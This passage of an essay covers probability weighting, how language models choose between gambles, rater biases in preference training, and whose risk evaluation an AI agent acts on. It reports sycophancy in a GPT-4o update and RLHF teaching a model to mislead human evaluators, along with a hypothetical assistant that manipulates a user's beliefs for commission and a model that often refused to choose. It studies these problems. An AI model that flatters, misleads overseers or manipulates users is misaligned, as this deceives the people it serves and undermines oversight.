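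The weighting function doesn't capture these distinctions, because it depends on an outcome's rank and probability, not on how bad the outcome is. With the 1992 parameters, a 1% chance of the worst loss gets a weight of 0.04 whether that loss is minor or catastrophic. A 90% chance of disaster gets a weight of only 0.77, so the agent takes a likely disaster less seriously than it should. A disaster that the agent has never encountered and considers impossible gets a weight of zero.

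Overweighting helps when the agent's estimates are too low. If the agent puts the chance of an accident at 1% and the true figure is 4%, a weighting that raises 1% to 4% happens to correct the error. But the same weighting would also raise an accurate 1% to 4%, so it is better to correct the estimate itself.

### Training losses that only clip

The gamblers and learning agents rank outcomes by value and then distort the probabilities. Clipping token ratios in a language model's training loss only limits how much individual tokens influence training, so clipping alone doesn't make any of these results apply to the model.

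The results would apply if a developer put the weighting function into the objective for a model's total reward, or into the rule an agent uses to pick actions. A model trained with clipping could still favor long shots for some other reason. To test this, researchers could train two models that differ only in the humanline changes and offer each the hundred tickets, first one at a time and then all together.

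## How models trained on human judgement handle probability and human error

A developer can deliberately build the human probability weighting function into an agent. Language models could also pick up human distortions of probability without anyone noticing, because they learn from text people wrote and answers people rated.

### How models choose between gambles

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 language models and 360 people in the United States the same three choices between gambles. One choice was between a 10% chance of $7 and a 20% chance of $4. They also turned the gains into losses, swapped the order of the options, and sometimes replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs.

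Leading models trained to reason before answering, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, mostly picked the option with the higher average payoff. Their choices had a correlation of 0.86 or more with those of a chooser that always maximises the average payoff. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1, the correlation was below 0.5, and their choices often changed with the order of the options or the switch from gains to losses. These models became less like the maximiser and more like people when they saw past payoffs instead of odds. The correlation for people was 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked gambles where people often don't choose the higher average payoff.

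When Ge and colleagues fitted prospect theory to the choices with stated odds, gamma was 0.79 for people and between 0.80 and 0.89 for six of the seven leading models, where 1 means no distortion of probabilities. Three pairs of gambles are too few to show that the models have inherited the human distortion, because different values of gamma can imply the same choices. With the other parameters fitted to GPT-5.1, a gamma of 0.81 implies choosing the gamble with the higher average payoff in all three pairs. So does a gamma of 1 with a linear value function, and so does the 1.16 fitted to some of the open reasoning models. The estimate for people is no more reliable, since it falls from 0.79 to 0.13 under another standard version of the theory. Ge and colleagues advise caution about all these values.

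Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, gave seven models 35 pairs of lotteries from an established experiment, repeating each pair 256 times. They switched off reasoning or told the models not to calculate averages. Prospect theory fit two models too poorly for their estimates to mean much. The table gives gamma for the other five, and the weight it implies for a 10% chance.

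| | Gamma | Weight of a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| People in the original experiment | 0.685 | 17% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.577 | 19% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.814 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.867 | 13% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 2.888 | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.645 | 0.03% |

Three of the models overweight the 10% chance, and two almost ignore it. Wang, Lin and colleagues also replaced the numbers with phrases such as "somewhat unlikely", matching each phrase to the odds the model took it to mean. The meaning should have stayed about the same, but the fitted loss aversion and gamma changed, and gamma usually rose.

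Other studies also disagree about the direction. Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, found that prospect theory often predicts models' choices and that their biases depend on the language of the scenario. In the gambling task of *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), models treated unlikely events as less likely than they were, and did so more than people did. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that neither expected utility nor prospect theory captures the choices of Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct.

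So language models have no general tendency to overweight rare outcomes as people do. These studies also provide little evidence about a 1% chance, where the dispute matters most. The smallest chance in Ge and colleagues' gambles was 10%. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) looks for the point at which a model is indifferent between two options, much as Tversky and Kahneman did with their students. With enough low-probability gambles, that method could measure the weight a model gives to a 1% chance much better than a few either-or choices can.

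### What training does to risk attitudes

Preference training could in principle turn a mild human bias into a strong one. Suppose 60% of raters prefer an answer that recommends the 1,000-dollar ticket to one that recommends the sure 40 dollars. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the first answer a reward that is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the reference model was equally likely to give either answer and β is 0.1, the best policy under the penalised objective multiplies the odds of recommending the ticket by e^4.05, or about 58, so it recommends the ticket 98% of the time.

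*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) warns of this kind of amplification. It proposes varying the parameter for how reliably raters choose the better answer, so that biased comparisons have less influence. This should weaken a bias, but it still treats the bias as unreliability. If most raters lean the same way, giving their comparisons less weight provides no evidence that the opposite answer is better.

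The most direct evidence on whether this happens comes from Ge and colleagues, who tested the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct after successive stages of training. With stated odds, gamma was 0.80 after supervised training on example answers and 0.81 after DPO. They found no systematic effect of DPO in the other Olmo models either, and suggest that training for mathematical reasoning distinguishes the two groups of models. But a test with only three pairs of gambles could easily miss a small effect, and DPO can only teach a bias about gambles if the preference data bear on such choices.

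Training can unintentionally change a model's risk attitude. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) fine-tuned five models on a standard set of 178 tasks that teach harmless, helpful and honest answers. The models then took less financial risk, even when the prompt encouraged them to take more. A 10% higher ethics score was associated with a 2% to 8% lower appetite for risk.

One of their tests let a model invest any part of 10 dollars at a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake and a 67% chance of losing it. Each dollar invested gains 15.5 cents on average, so a model that keeps its money gives up an expected profit. But this test can't show whether a model distorts probabilities, because the 1992 weighting function leaves a chance of one in three almost unchanged. The experiment also used supervised examples rather than people's ratings, so it doesn't show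 that models pick up probability weighting from raters. It does show that caution can be a side effect of training, which is relevant to whether developers should leave risk attitudes to chance.

Training also affects how much a prompt can change a model's risk tolerance. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave models a 13-question risk test that financial planners use. With a neutral prompt, all the models scored as average. When the prompt changed from cautious to aggressive, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 10 points higher and the instruction-tuned version scored 27 points higher. A developer who measures a model's risk tolerance with one prompt may therefore learn little about how it will behave when a user asks it to play a bold investor.

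Developers can also deliberately train a model to have a particular risk attitude. Wang, Li and Chen generated choices from a utility function they had selected and used these for supervised training and DPO. This changed models' risk attitudes more reliably than prompts did. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) used DPO to make models follow the risk preferences of particular personas. Both results suggest that preference training can teach a risk attitude when the data are about risk.

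The evidence on where models' biases come from is mixed. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites one study in which intuitive biases of earlier GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT, and another in which instruction tuning introduced biases that the base model lacked. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) compared models trained on each other's instruction data and traced the biases mainly to pretraining. These studies cover cognitive biases in general, such as framing effects, so they bear on probability weighting only by analogy.

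### Predicting what people will choose

A model can predict a distortion in human judgement without having the same distortion. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 pairs of open models. Each pair had a base model, trained only to predict text, and an "aligned" version trained further, usually on both examples and preferences. For each human decision, they recorded the probability each model assigned to the possible choices.

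The main test used 10,050 decisions from multi-round games in which people bargained, haggled over prices, judged a seller's claims or chose whether to cooperate. The base model predicted people's decisions better than the aligned model in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters reward cooperative and fair behaviour, so aligned models predict less bluffing and retaliation than actually occurs.

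Lotteries gave the opposite result. On a separate set of 1,001 choices between two lotteries, with about 30 people answering each choice, the aligned model predicted better in 62 of 90 pairs of models. Shapira and colleagues argue that this is because people come closer to the textbook answer in simple problems, and training moves models towards it too. They found some evidence for this in one-shot games, where aligned models' predictions were closer to the game-theoretic equilibrium, but they didn't run a similar check for lotteries.

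The lottery result could also arise because aligned models better understand how people distort probabilities, or because they read the problem better. To separate these explanations, a test could use only the lotteries where the option with the higher average payoff differs from the one favoured by the 1992 weighting function. On those lotteries, the aligned models should lose their advantage if training moves them towards the textbook answer, but their advantage should grow if training teaches them how people weight probabilities. Neither result would settle how the models themselves choose, since a model can predict human mistakes without making them.

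### When an answer only has to seem good

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It is the best-known example of training passing a human error of judgement on to a model, though here people misjudge the quality of an answer rather than how much weight to give a rare event.

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update made several changes, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting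 sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

OpenAI's evaluations of the update before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went with the users' reactions. It later said this was the wrong decision. A developer can't catch this kind of failure by asking users whether they like the answers, because the training already favours answers that users like.

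OpenAI's account is an after-the-fact explanation that doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Controlled experiments give clearer evidence. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. Ordinary RLHF made the model better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. After RLHF, people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for questions about long texts and 18 for programming.

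Changes of this size can make a model look much better than it is. Suppose half of a model's answers are right and raters accept 80% of those. If training raises the share of wrong answers they accept from 40% to 64%, overall approval goes from 60% to 72% while accuracy stays at 50%. Users who already overestimate models' accuracy would have little reason to notice that it hadn't improved.

Myra Cheng and colleagues tested flattery directly in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). People who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. Personal conflicts have no agreed correct answer, so the experiment shows harm to people's behaviour rather than to the accuracy of answers.

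These results count against treating perceived quality as the goal of training, and the humanline argument takes perceived utility as its target. But the results don't test the weighting function. Flattery and overweighting rare outcomes can occur separately, since a model could flatter people while stating and using every probability correctly. Clipping token ratios, as in humanline training, doesn't reward flattery. To connect the two problems, an experiment would need raters who judge advice about gambles, and could then check whether a model trained on their approval recommends more long shots than one trained on the average payout.

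### Ratings without a settled preference

Both sides of the dispute assume that ratings reveal something stable about people, either how they perceive an outcome or how much they value it. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many ratings don't, because people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or make up an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

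Ghafouri and colleagues looked for raters who had scored the same or similar material more than once in two datasets with 100-point scales. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot answers, 20% of the pairs of scores differed by at least 15 points. One rater gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one rater gave a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

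The overall figure for PluriHarms, 36% of pairs, probably overstates the problem. It comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that four of them differed in meaning, so a rater could reasonably score the two prompts differently. Raters still disagreed with themselves a lot on the three equivalent pairs, where 29% of the scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

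Inconsistent raters also gave lower harm scores, by 13 points on average. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether the request was harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that the inconsistency doesn't average out like random noise. The scale may explain some of the 13-point gap, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these raters would produce a better model, and they accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

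Inconsistency and probability weighting are different problems. Someone who always gives a 1% chance a weight of 0.055 would pass a test of consistency over time, even if she might regret her choices after learning more. Someone who scores the same greeting 10 on one occasion and 100 on another fails the test, though no probability has been distorted. Developers can therefore use consistency checks to remove some worthless ratings, but not to decide whether to correct the remaining ones for probability weighting. The findings are a problem whether objectives use perceived or true probabilities, because a rater with no settled view of an answer gives a developer neither a stable perception to copy nor a stable value to combine with true probabilities.

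### Explaining a risk that people will misread

A model of human misperception can also help an assistant convey the truth. Suppose a patient asks about a drug that causes a serious side effect in 1% of people. Wang, Lin and colleagues reproduce figures from a 2024 study in which people took "possible" to mean 60%, "unlikely" to mean 25% and "very unlikely" to mean 10%. If an assistant calls the side effect "possible", that is true, but the patient may greatly overestimate the risk. An assistant that anticipates this would tell the patient that the risk is 1%.

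It could add that 99 people in 100 don't have the side effect, since people respond differently to a survival rate than to the matching death rate. It could also show her a sample of 100 outcomes alongside the odds, the combination that worked in Oprea and Vieider's experiment.

This argument needs testing with real patients, and the choice of score would matter. Scoring the assistant by how much patients like its answer could reward reassurance. Researchers should instead ask each patient what she now thinks the chance is, and score the assistant by how close her estimate is to 1%.

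Even a patient who correctly believes that the chance of a side effect is 1% may act as if it were about 4%, the decision weight for a loss with the 1992 parameters. To make her act as if it were 1%, the assistant would have to tell her that roughly 1 person in 800 gets the side effect. This would give her a false belief to cancel a decision weight that she might, on reflection, want to keep.

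## Whose evaluation should count

When an assistant decides for a patient, or for someone who could buy a lottery ticket, it has to rely on somebody's evaluation of the risk. Philosophers and economists have defended several standards: the person's actual choices, what she would prefer if she knew the facts, her attitude to risk combined with the true odds, her welfare, or the interests of everyone the decision affects.

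Suppose she values money linearly, believes the 1,000-dollar ticket has a 2% chance of winning when the true chance is 1%, and weights probabilities like the median student in 1992. The standards then give the ticket different values.

| What counts | How the assistant values the ticket | Value in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Her choices as they stand | Her 2%, with her decision weight | 81 |
| Her informed preferences | The true 1%, with whatever weight she would still give it | 55 if she keeps her weighting, 10 if she drops it |
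| Her risk attitude | The true 1%, with a weight she accepts as her own policy | Anything from a few cents to 55 or more |
| Her welfare | The true 1%, plus any pleasure she takes in hoping | 10 plus the value of that pleasure |
| Everyone's interests | As for her welfare, plus gains and losses to others | Depends on who else it affects |

Her false belief directly affects the calculation only if we accept her choices as they stand. Under the welfare standard, the belief matters through how it makes her feel. The remaining disagreement is mostly about her decision weight.

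### Choices as they stand

Many welfare economists measure how well off people are by the preferences their behaviour reveals. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) attributes this mainly to worries about paternalism. A person usually knows her own circumstances better than an official or a company does, and she has to live with the result. A company that offers to correct her errors may be wrong about them, or may profit from the correction.

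But she values the ticket at 81 dollars because she thinks it has a 2% chance of winning, when its true chance is lower. John Stuart Mill gave the classic case of a man who is about to cross a bridge without knowing it is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, since the man wants to cross the river and doesn't want to fall into it.

A defender of her choices can argue that people have a right to make their own mistakes. That is a good reason for an assistant to buy the ticket when she tells it to, at least once it has told her the odds. It is a weaker reason to buy one when she says "do something sensible with this 40 dollars", because she hasn't made the mistake yet and has asked for help partly to avoid it.

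AI systems also influence the choices they are supposed to respect. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through their interactions with these systems. If a developer checks only whether a system satisfied the preferences its users expressed, he can't tell whether it respected what they wanted or changed it. An assistant that earns a commission on lottery tickets could persuade a user that her chance of winning is 3%, and then fully satisfy her preferences by selling her a ticket.

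### Informed preferences

A natural fix is to correct the 2% estimate and leave the rest of her outlook unchanged. The assistant then serves her own goals, as the bystander at the bridge does, without deciding what she should want.

But nobody can observe what she would prefer if she knew more. A developer has to guess, and his guess may reflect his own tastes more than hers. It is also unclear which facts we should imagine her knowing. The chance of winning is relevant, but so is what it feels like to lose 99 times in a row, and she might give up lotteries if she fully grasped that. In the experiments where people revised their choices, the procedure may have influenced their new choices.

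A developer can limit the damage by correcting only the odds and the payoffs, for which there is independent evidence, and by asking her about the rest. With the odds corrected, she values the ticket at 55 dollars and still prefers it to 40. Someone who regards all overweighting as a mistake will think the assistant has left part of the mistake uncorrected, but whether it has depends on what a decision weight is.

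### Risk attitudes and the true odds

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two people planning dinner. Nate and Kate both think restaurant A is more than twice as good as restaurant B. They agree that they have a 50% chance of getting a table at A and are certain to get one at B. Nate tries A, but Kate goes to B. Under expected utility theory, both should try A, yet Kate has the odds right and likes the same food as Nate. She chooses B because she cares more about avoiding the worst case.

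The philosopher Lara Buchak argued in 2013 that a person like Kate can be perfectly rational. In her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, each person has a risk function r as well as utilities and probabilities. To evaluate a gamble, she starts with the worst outcome, because she is sure to do at least that well. She then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by r of the chance of getting at least that far:

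REU = u(worst) + r(chance of at least the next outcome) × (u(next) − u(worst)) + …

A person whose utility equals dollars might weight each improvement by r(p) = p², where p is her chance of getting it. She holds a gamble with a 50% chance of nothing, a 30% chance of 100 dollars and a 20% chance of 200. Her 50% chance of at least 100 dollars adds 0.5² × 100 = 25, and her 20% chance of a further 100 adds 0.2² × 100 = 4. The gamble is worth 29 to her, so she would give it up for a sure 30 dollars, although its expected utility is 70. If r(p) were p, the formula would give the expected utility.

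For gains, this is the same arithmetic as in cumulative prospect theory, with r in place of the weighting function. Unlike Tversky and Kahneman, Buchak wanted to say which choices are rational. Her theory requires only that r run from 0 to 1 and never fall as the chance rises. It therefore allows both r(p) = p², under which the lottery ticket is worth 10 cents, and the 1992 curve, under which it is worth 55 dollars.

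A decision weight, unlike a false belief, is therefore not necessarily an error. Someone who knows that the ticket wins 1% of the time but gives that chance a weight of 0.055 may not be wrong about anything. She may have decided that a small chance of a large sum is worth more to her than its expected value.

The classic evidence for this view is a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953:

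| Choice | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 million dollars for certain | 89% chance of 1 million, 10% chance of 5 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Two | 11% chance of 1 million | 10% chance of 5 million |

Most people take the certain million in choice one and the riskier option in choice two. Expected utility theory doesn't allow both preferences, whatever utilities these sums have, because in each choice the riskier option gives up an 11% chance of 1 million for a 10% chance of 5 million. Buchak's formula does allow both. For example, if 5 million has twice the utility of 1 million and r(p) is p², the certain million scores 1 and the riskier option scores 0.990 in choice one. In choice two, the riskier option scores 0.020 and the safer one scores 0.012.

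Defenders of expected utility reply that outcomes include more than sums of money. A person who turns down a guaranteed million dollars and ends up with nothing will feel terrible, and the utility of that outcome should include the feeling. The reply works if the feeling is bad enough. If 5 million is worth twice as much to the person as 1 million, the disappointment has to be more than nine times as bad as a million dollars is good, which is hard to believe. If 5 million is worth only 1.2 times as much, the disappointment has to be only slightly worse than a million dollars is good, which some people might well report. Critics object that if defenders can add feelings whenever a choice doesn't fit the theory, the theory doesn't rule out any choice.

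Expected-utility theorists also argue that other policies lead to losses over many gambles. Buchak's defenders can answer that a person retires once and may face a dangerous operation once, so the average over many repetitions is of little use to her. This answer is reasonable for large, isolated decisions but weak for repeated ones, such as buying a weekly lottery ticket.

An assistant can use the true 1% whether Buchak or her critics are right. If Buchak is right, it also needs the person's risk function, and if her critics are right, it needs to know how much that person would regret a loss or enjoy the suspense.

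Measuring a risk attitude well enough to act on it is harder. Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that developers should fit any formal theory to people's hypothetical choices between lotteries, because the results depend too much on the stakes, the probabilities and the context. They prefer asking people directly how willing they are to take risks. The answers are more reliable but coarse. An assistant might learn from them that a client is cautious, but not what r(0.01) is.

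*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) makes a similar separation for AI models, dividing a model's decision into its beliefs about the facts, the risk it perceives in the situation, and its resulting action. The framework measures risk attitude from the last step alone. A developer could use this framework to tell whether an assistant's reckless recommendation came from wrong odds or from a high tolerance for risk, which need different remedies.

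### Fear and welfare in Happyville

Economists who study public risks have argued for decades about what to do when people are afraid of something harmless. Their standard example comes from *Trouble in Happyville* (Portney, 1992). Happyville has 1,000 adults, who all believe that a natural contaminant in the drinking water may be causing the town's high cancer rate. Each is truly willing to pay 1,000 dollars a year to have it removed. The world's ten best risk assessors, several of whom work for an activist group against environmental cancer, find no sign that the contaminant causes cancer, even at much higher doses. The town's director of environmental protection has explained this repeatedly and well, but the residents distrust officials and remain frightened.

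Portney asked his readers to estimate the annual benefit of removing the contaminant. Economists usually measure benefits by what people are willing to pay, which gives $1 million. If only informed preferences count, the benefit is zero, because the residents would pay nothing if they believed the assessors.

Risk attitudes make little difference here, because the residents are mistaken about the facts. The case would be harder to judge if they accepted that the water carried a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal cancer each year. Suppose that removing this risk would be worth 10 dollars to each of them if they weighed the chance at its true size. The 1992 formula for losses multiplies a chance that small by about 72, so they would pay around 720 dollars, although nobody has shown that the formula holds for such tiny chances. These residents would have no false belief to correct, so an official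 who rejected their valuation would be overruling their attitude to risk.

Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Regulation in Happyville*, compare two well-meaning directors deciding whether to clean harmless water. The populist maximises the residents' welfare according to their beliefs, so he cleans it. The paternalist uses his own, correct beliefs. Salanié and Treich show that he may clean the water too, even though he knows it is harmless, because he has to take account of how the residents respond.

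For example, suppose each resident spends 400 dollars a year on bottled water to avoid the tap, and would go back to the tap if the town treated the supply. Treatment would then save each resident 400 dollars a year, even though it would make nobody healthier. If it costs less than that per resident, the paternalist should build the plant.

In *Mad Cows, Terrorism and Junk Food* (2008), Olof Johansson-Stenman added the fear itself to the calculation. Well-being in his model depends on both the objective risk and the subjective one, because people suffer mentally from risks they believe in. *Should policy be concerned with objective or subjective risks?*, an abstract that appears to be earlier, uses the same framework. It states the premise that policy should serve people's expected welfare rather than their preferences, even though this sometimes implies a degree of paternalism. Suppose that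 being free of the worry is worth 200 dollars a year to each resident of Happyville. The directors then decide as follows:

| Yearly cost of treatment per resident | Populist | Paternalist who ignores fear | Paternalist who counts fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 dollars | Builds | Builds | Builds |
| 500 dollars | Builds | Doesn't build | Builds |
| 800 dollars | Builds | Doesn't build | Doesn't build |

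The main objection to counting fear is that a more frightened town gets more money, which gives activists and sellers of water filters a reason to frighten it. Part of the answer is in the table, where fear counts for the 200 dollars of suffering it causes, not the 1,000 dollars that residents would pay to avoid an imaginary cancer. Johansson-Stenman also derives rules for when a government should pay to inform people instead, and for taxes that correct for the harm people do to themselves by misjudging a risk. For instance, if people underestimate the harm from junk food, a tax can bring their purchases closer to what they would buy if they knew the true risk.

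A worse problem is that judging policies by welfare alone can justify deception. A sham treatment plant that cost 50 dollars per resident would end the fear and the spending on bottled water more cheaply than a real one. If the only objection is that residents would eventually find out and trust officials even less, honesty depends on the chance of discovery. Most people would rather add a rule against lying, which means using a standard other than welfare alone.

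Real disputes are rarely as clear-cut as Happyville. *The Perception and Excessive Valuation of Small, Publicized Drinking Water Risks* reports a survey about bisphenol A from plastic bottles, the herbicide atrazine and traces of prescription drugs in water. Respondents were willing to pay inordinate amounts to reduce these risks, even when they weren't sure they faced them.

In the late 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency compared the public's worries about health risks with its own experts' ranking. Radioactive waste was among the public's top five concerns, but the experts didn't rank it at all. The public put indoor radon near the bottom, although the experts rated it high. *The Laws of Fear* (Sunstein, 2001) uses the comparison to contrast technocrats, who want regulators to follow the science, with populists, who think a democracy should respond to what its citizens fear.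 The psychologist Paul Slovic leans towards the populists. He credits ordinary people with a "rival rationality" because he thinks risk is more than a matter of numbers.

Sunstein answers that Slovic's own findings undermine this. Slovic's surveys show that ordinary people rely on their own ideas about toxicology, such as that no dose of a cancer-causing chemical is safe. Sunstein concludes that policy should usually follow the actual risk. I think both have a point, because they are mostly talking about different things. If people object more to a death from a risk that a company imposed than to one from a risk the victim freely took, they are expressing a value, and an expert on radiation has no special authority over it. But thinking that radon is harmless is a factual mistake.

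The same reasoning applies to an assistant that books travel for a client who is terrified of flying. Suppose the chance of dying is 1 in 10 million by air, 1 in 5 million by train and 1 in 100,000 by car. The assistant should book the train if there is a 40% chance that the client would panic about a flight and drive instead, because her risk of dying if it booked the flight would be about 1 in 250,000, some 20 times the risk of the train. An assistant that looked only at the risk of each mode of travel would book the flight. The assistant needs a model of her fear to predict what she will do, but it still uses the true probabilities to decide what is best for her.

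### The interests of other people

Portney ended his puzzle by supposing that the contaminant came from a factory and that the residents sued. He asked whether a reader who put the benefit of clean water at 1 million dollars a year would also make the factory pay that much in annual damages for a substance that the best assessors think is harmless. Many people who would let the residents spend their own money to relieve their fears will hesitate to make the factory pay.

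The question of whose evaluation should count arises whenever an AI agent exposes other people to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a passenger who hates being late. Her self-driving car calculates that going 30 miles an hour over the speed limit gives it the best chance of arriving on time. She may think the chance of a crash is one in a million when it is really one in ten thousand. Respect for her autonomy is no reason for a pedestrian to bear the extra risk. When the risk falls on others, the car should give almost no weight to the probability she perceives, and only limited weight even to a risk attitude she endorses on reflection.

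An agent that weighed everyone's interests equally would be a poor assistant, though, because people want an assistant to take their side, as a lawyer or an accountant does. Adding up expected harms also doesn't answer every moral question. Injuring one particular person and tossing a coin to decide which of two people is injured produce the same expected number of injuries, but the coin toss seems fairer. A more practical arrangement lets the agent favour its user within limits that protect other people, just as road laws limit human drivers.

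When people disagree, it may also be unclear whose beliefs are distorted. In 2014, Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong proposed a test for such cases, which counts an arrangement as inefficient if it lowers total welfare under every belief that lies between the ones the people involved hold. For example, two people might bet 100 dollars against each other on an election, each 80% sure of winning and each paying a 10-dollar fee. Each expects to gain 50 dollars, but whatever the true chance, one wins exactly what the other loses, and the fees leave them 20 dollars poorer together. The bet is therefore inefficient under this test, and no one has to decide who is right about the election to reach that conclusion.

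Such a test could be useful for AI agents that trade with one another, because two assistants that faithfully act on their users' opposite mistakes could keep betting until fees used up the money. It doesn't resolve the Happyville case, however. Treatment at 800 dollars per resident is worthwhile if the residents are right but wasteful if the assessors are, so somebody still has to choose between them.

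### Whom an artificial agent stands in for

The philosopher Johanna Thoma points out that an artificial agent may be acting for an individual user or for someone who controls many agents at once, such as a developer or a regulator. She calls the question of whom it acts for the moral proxy problem. The question matters especially in risky decisions, where the two parties often want different behaviour.

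Her main example is a rescue centre that can send its team to only one of two accidents. The team would certainly save one person at the first, while at the second it would have a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise save nobody. Many thoughtful people would choose the certain rescue, and this seems neither irrational nor immoral. But suppose a developer's software will make the same decision a hundred times. Always choosing the certain rescue would save 100 people, while always choosing the gamble would save 150 on average, with less than a 0.1% chance of saving fewer than 100. From the developer's position, insisting on the certain rescue looks indefensible.

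Thoma concludes that agents acting for users should sometimes be cautious, and that agents acting for developers or regulators should be neutral towards risk. She assumes both sides know the odds, so her argument supports letting a user's attitude to risk influence some decisions, but not copying the user's false beliefs.

The case for neutrality depends on how large the gamble's average advantage is, so it is weaker than the example makes it look. Thoma also mentions a version in which the gamble has only a 34% chance of saving three people, barely better on average than the certain rescue. Over a hundred independent rescues, that gamble saves fewer people than the certain option nearly half the time. Reducing the chance of doing worse to 1% would take about 27,000 rescues.

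The rescues also have to be independent of one another, and the decisions of one AI model often aren't. If the model's estimate of the gamble's chance of success is 50% and the true chance is 30%, every copy makes the same mistake, and together they save about 90 people on average instead of 100. A developer who controls many copies has more gambles to average over than any user, but also faces a risk that users don't, because one error can affect every copy.

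Thoma sees merit in each answer. Giving users control respects reasonable disagreement about risk and spares them responsibility for decisions they would never have made. Giving developers or regulators control saves more lives in cases like hers, but it lets companies and governments make decisions that individuals used to make. She also thinks the choice complicates shared responsibility. If users' caution leads to more deaths overall, it seems unfair to blame the developer who deferred to them. Clatterbuck and colleagues are more comfortable with shared responsibility. They regard an agent's actions as joint actions of the agent, its user and its developer. They think only the people involved can be held accountable, because the agent doesn't understand the moral significance of what it does. The developer's decisions about who supervises the agent affect how much responsibility the user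 and developer each bear.

Models have been moving towards the developer's answer. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* offered OpenAI's models an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. GPT-4.1 treated about 7.6 tokens for certain as equally good. The figure was 9.3 for GPT-5.1 and 9.5 for GPT-5.6, which counts as risk-neutral because the test used whole-token steps. Many recent models treated each scenario as pure arithmetic and were surprisingly insensitive to the stakes and to legal and moral constraints. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and more sensitive to the setting, and Claude Opus 5.5 was so cautious that it often refused to choose.

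If these results carry over from gambles to real tasks, users are getting agents with very different attitudes to risk without having chosen those attitudes. The benchmark used only even odds, so it doesn't show how the models would treat a 1% chance.

### Proxy agents and off-the-shelf tools

Clatterbuck and colleagues organize the design options around two models. A proxy agent represents its user, so it should take the risks she would take. An assistant that writes emails and arranges meetings in someone's name is a natural proxy. An off-the-shelf tool is meant to get good results, so its developer sets the risk attitude or offers a few to choose from. A retirement fund is closer to this second model.

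Which model fits depends partly on why a person's risk attitude matters to her. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a cautious client whose adviser secretly stakes her savings on a wild bet and wins, leaving her slightly richer than a safe investment would have. She has lost nothing she values if her caution is only a way of getting money, but she has lost something if she also cares about not having her future gambled with. A proxy would have protected her in either case, whereas a tool that made the same bet would look successful if judged by its returns.

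Many designs fall between the two. A developer could copy the user's attitude completely, copy it but exclude extreme attitudes, or start from a neutral default and let the user adjust it within limits. The developer could also offer a menu of agents with fixed attitudes, or make a single agent more careful with large sums than with restaurant bookings.

Investment brokers already let clients choose among portfolios with different levels of risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a broker's table of three model portfolios for 1970 to 2014. In the conservative one, 10,000 dollars grew to about 390,000, with a worst loss of 14%. In the aggressive one, it grew to about 892,000, with a worst loss of 44%. A client can choose among the three without telling anyone how she weights a 1% chance, though the broker limits her options by not offering an all-stock portfolio.

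Even a strict proxy, meant to do what its user would do, could copy her attitude to risk but correct her beliefs, rather than use the probabilities she perceives. Human representatives do something similar. If a client wrongly thinks she is certain to win in court, her lawyer tells her she is wrong, but may still reject a settlement if she insists. To represent her faithfully, the lawyer has to share her aims and perhaps her willingness to take risks, but not her mistakes about the evidence.

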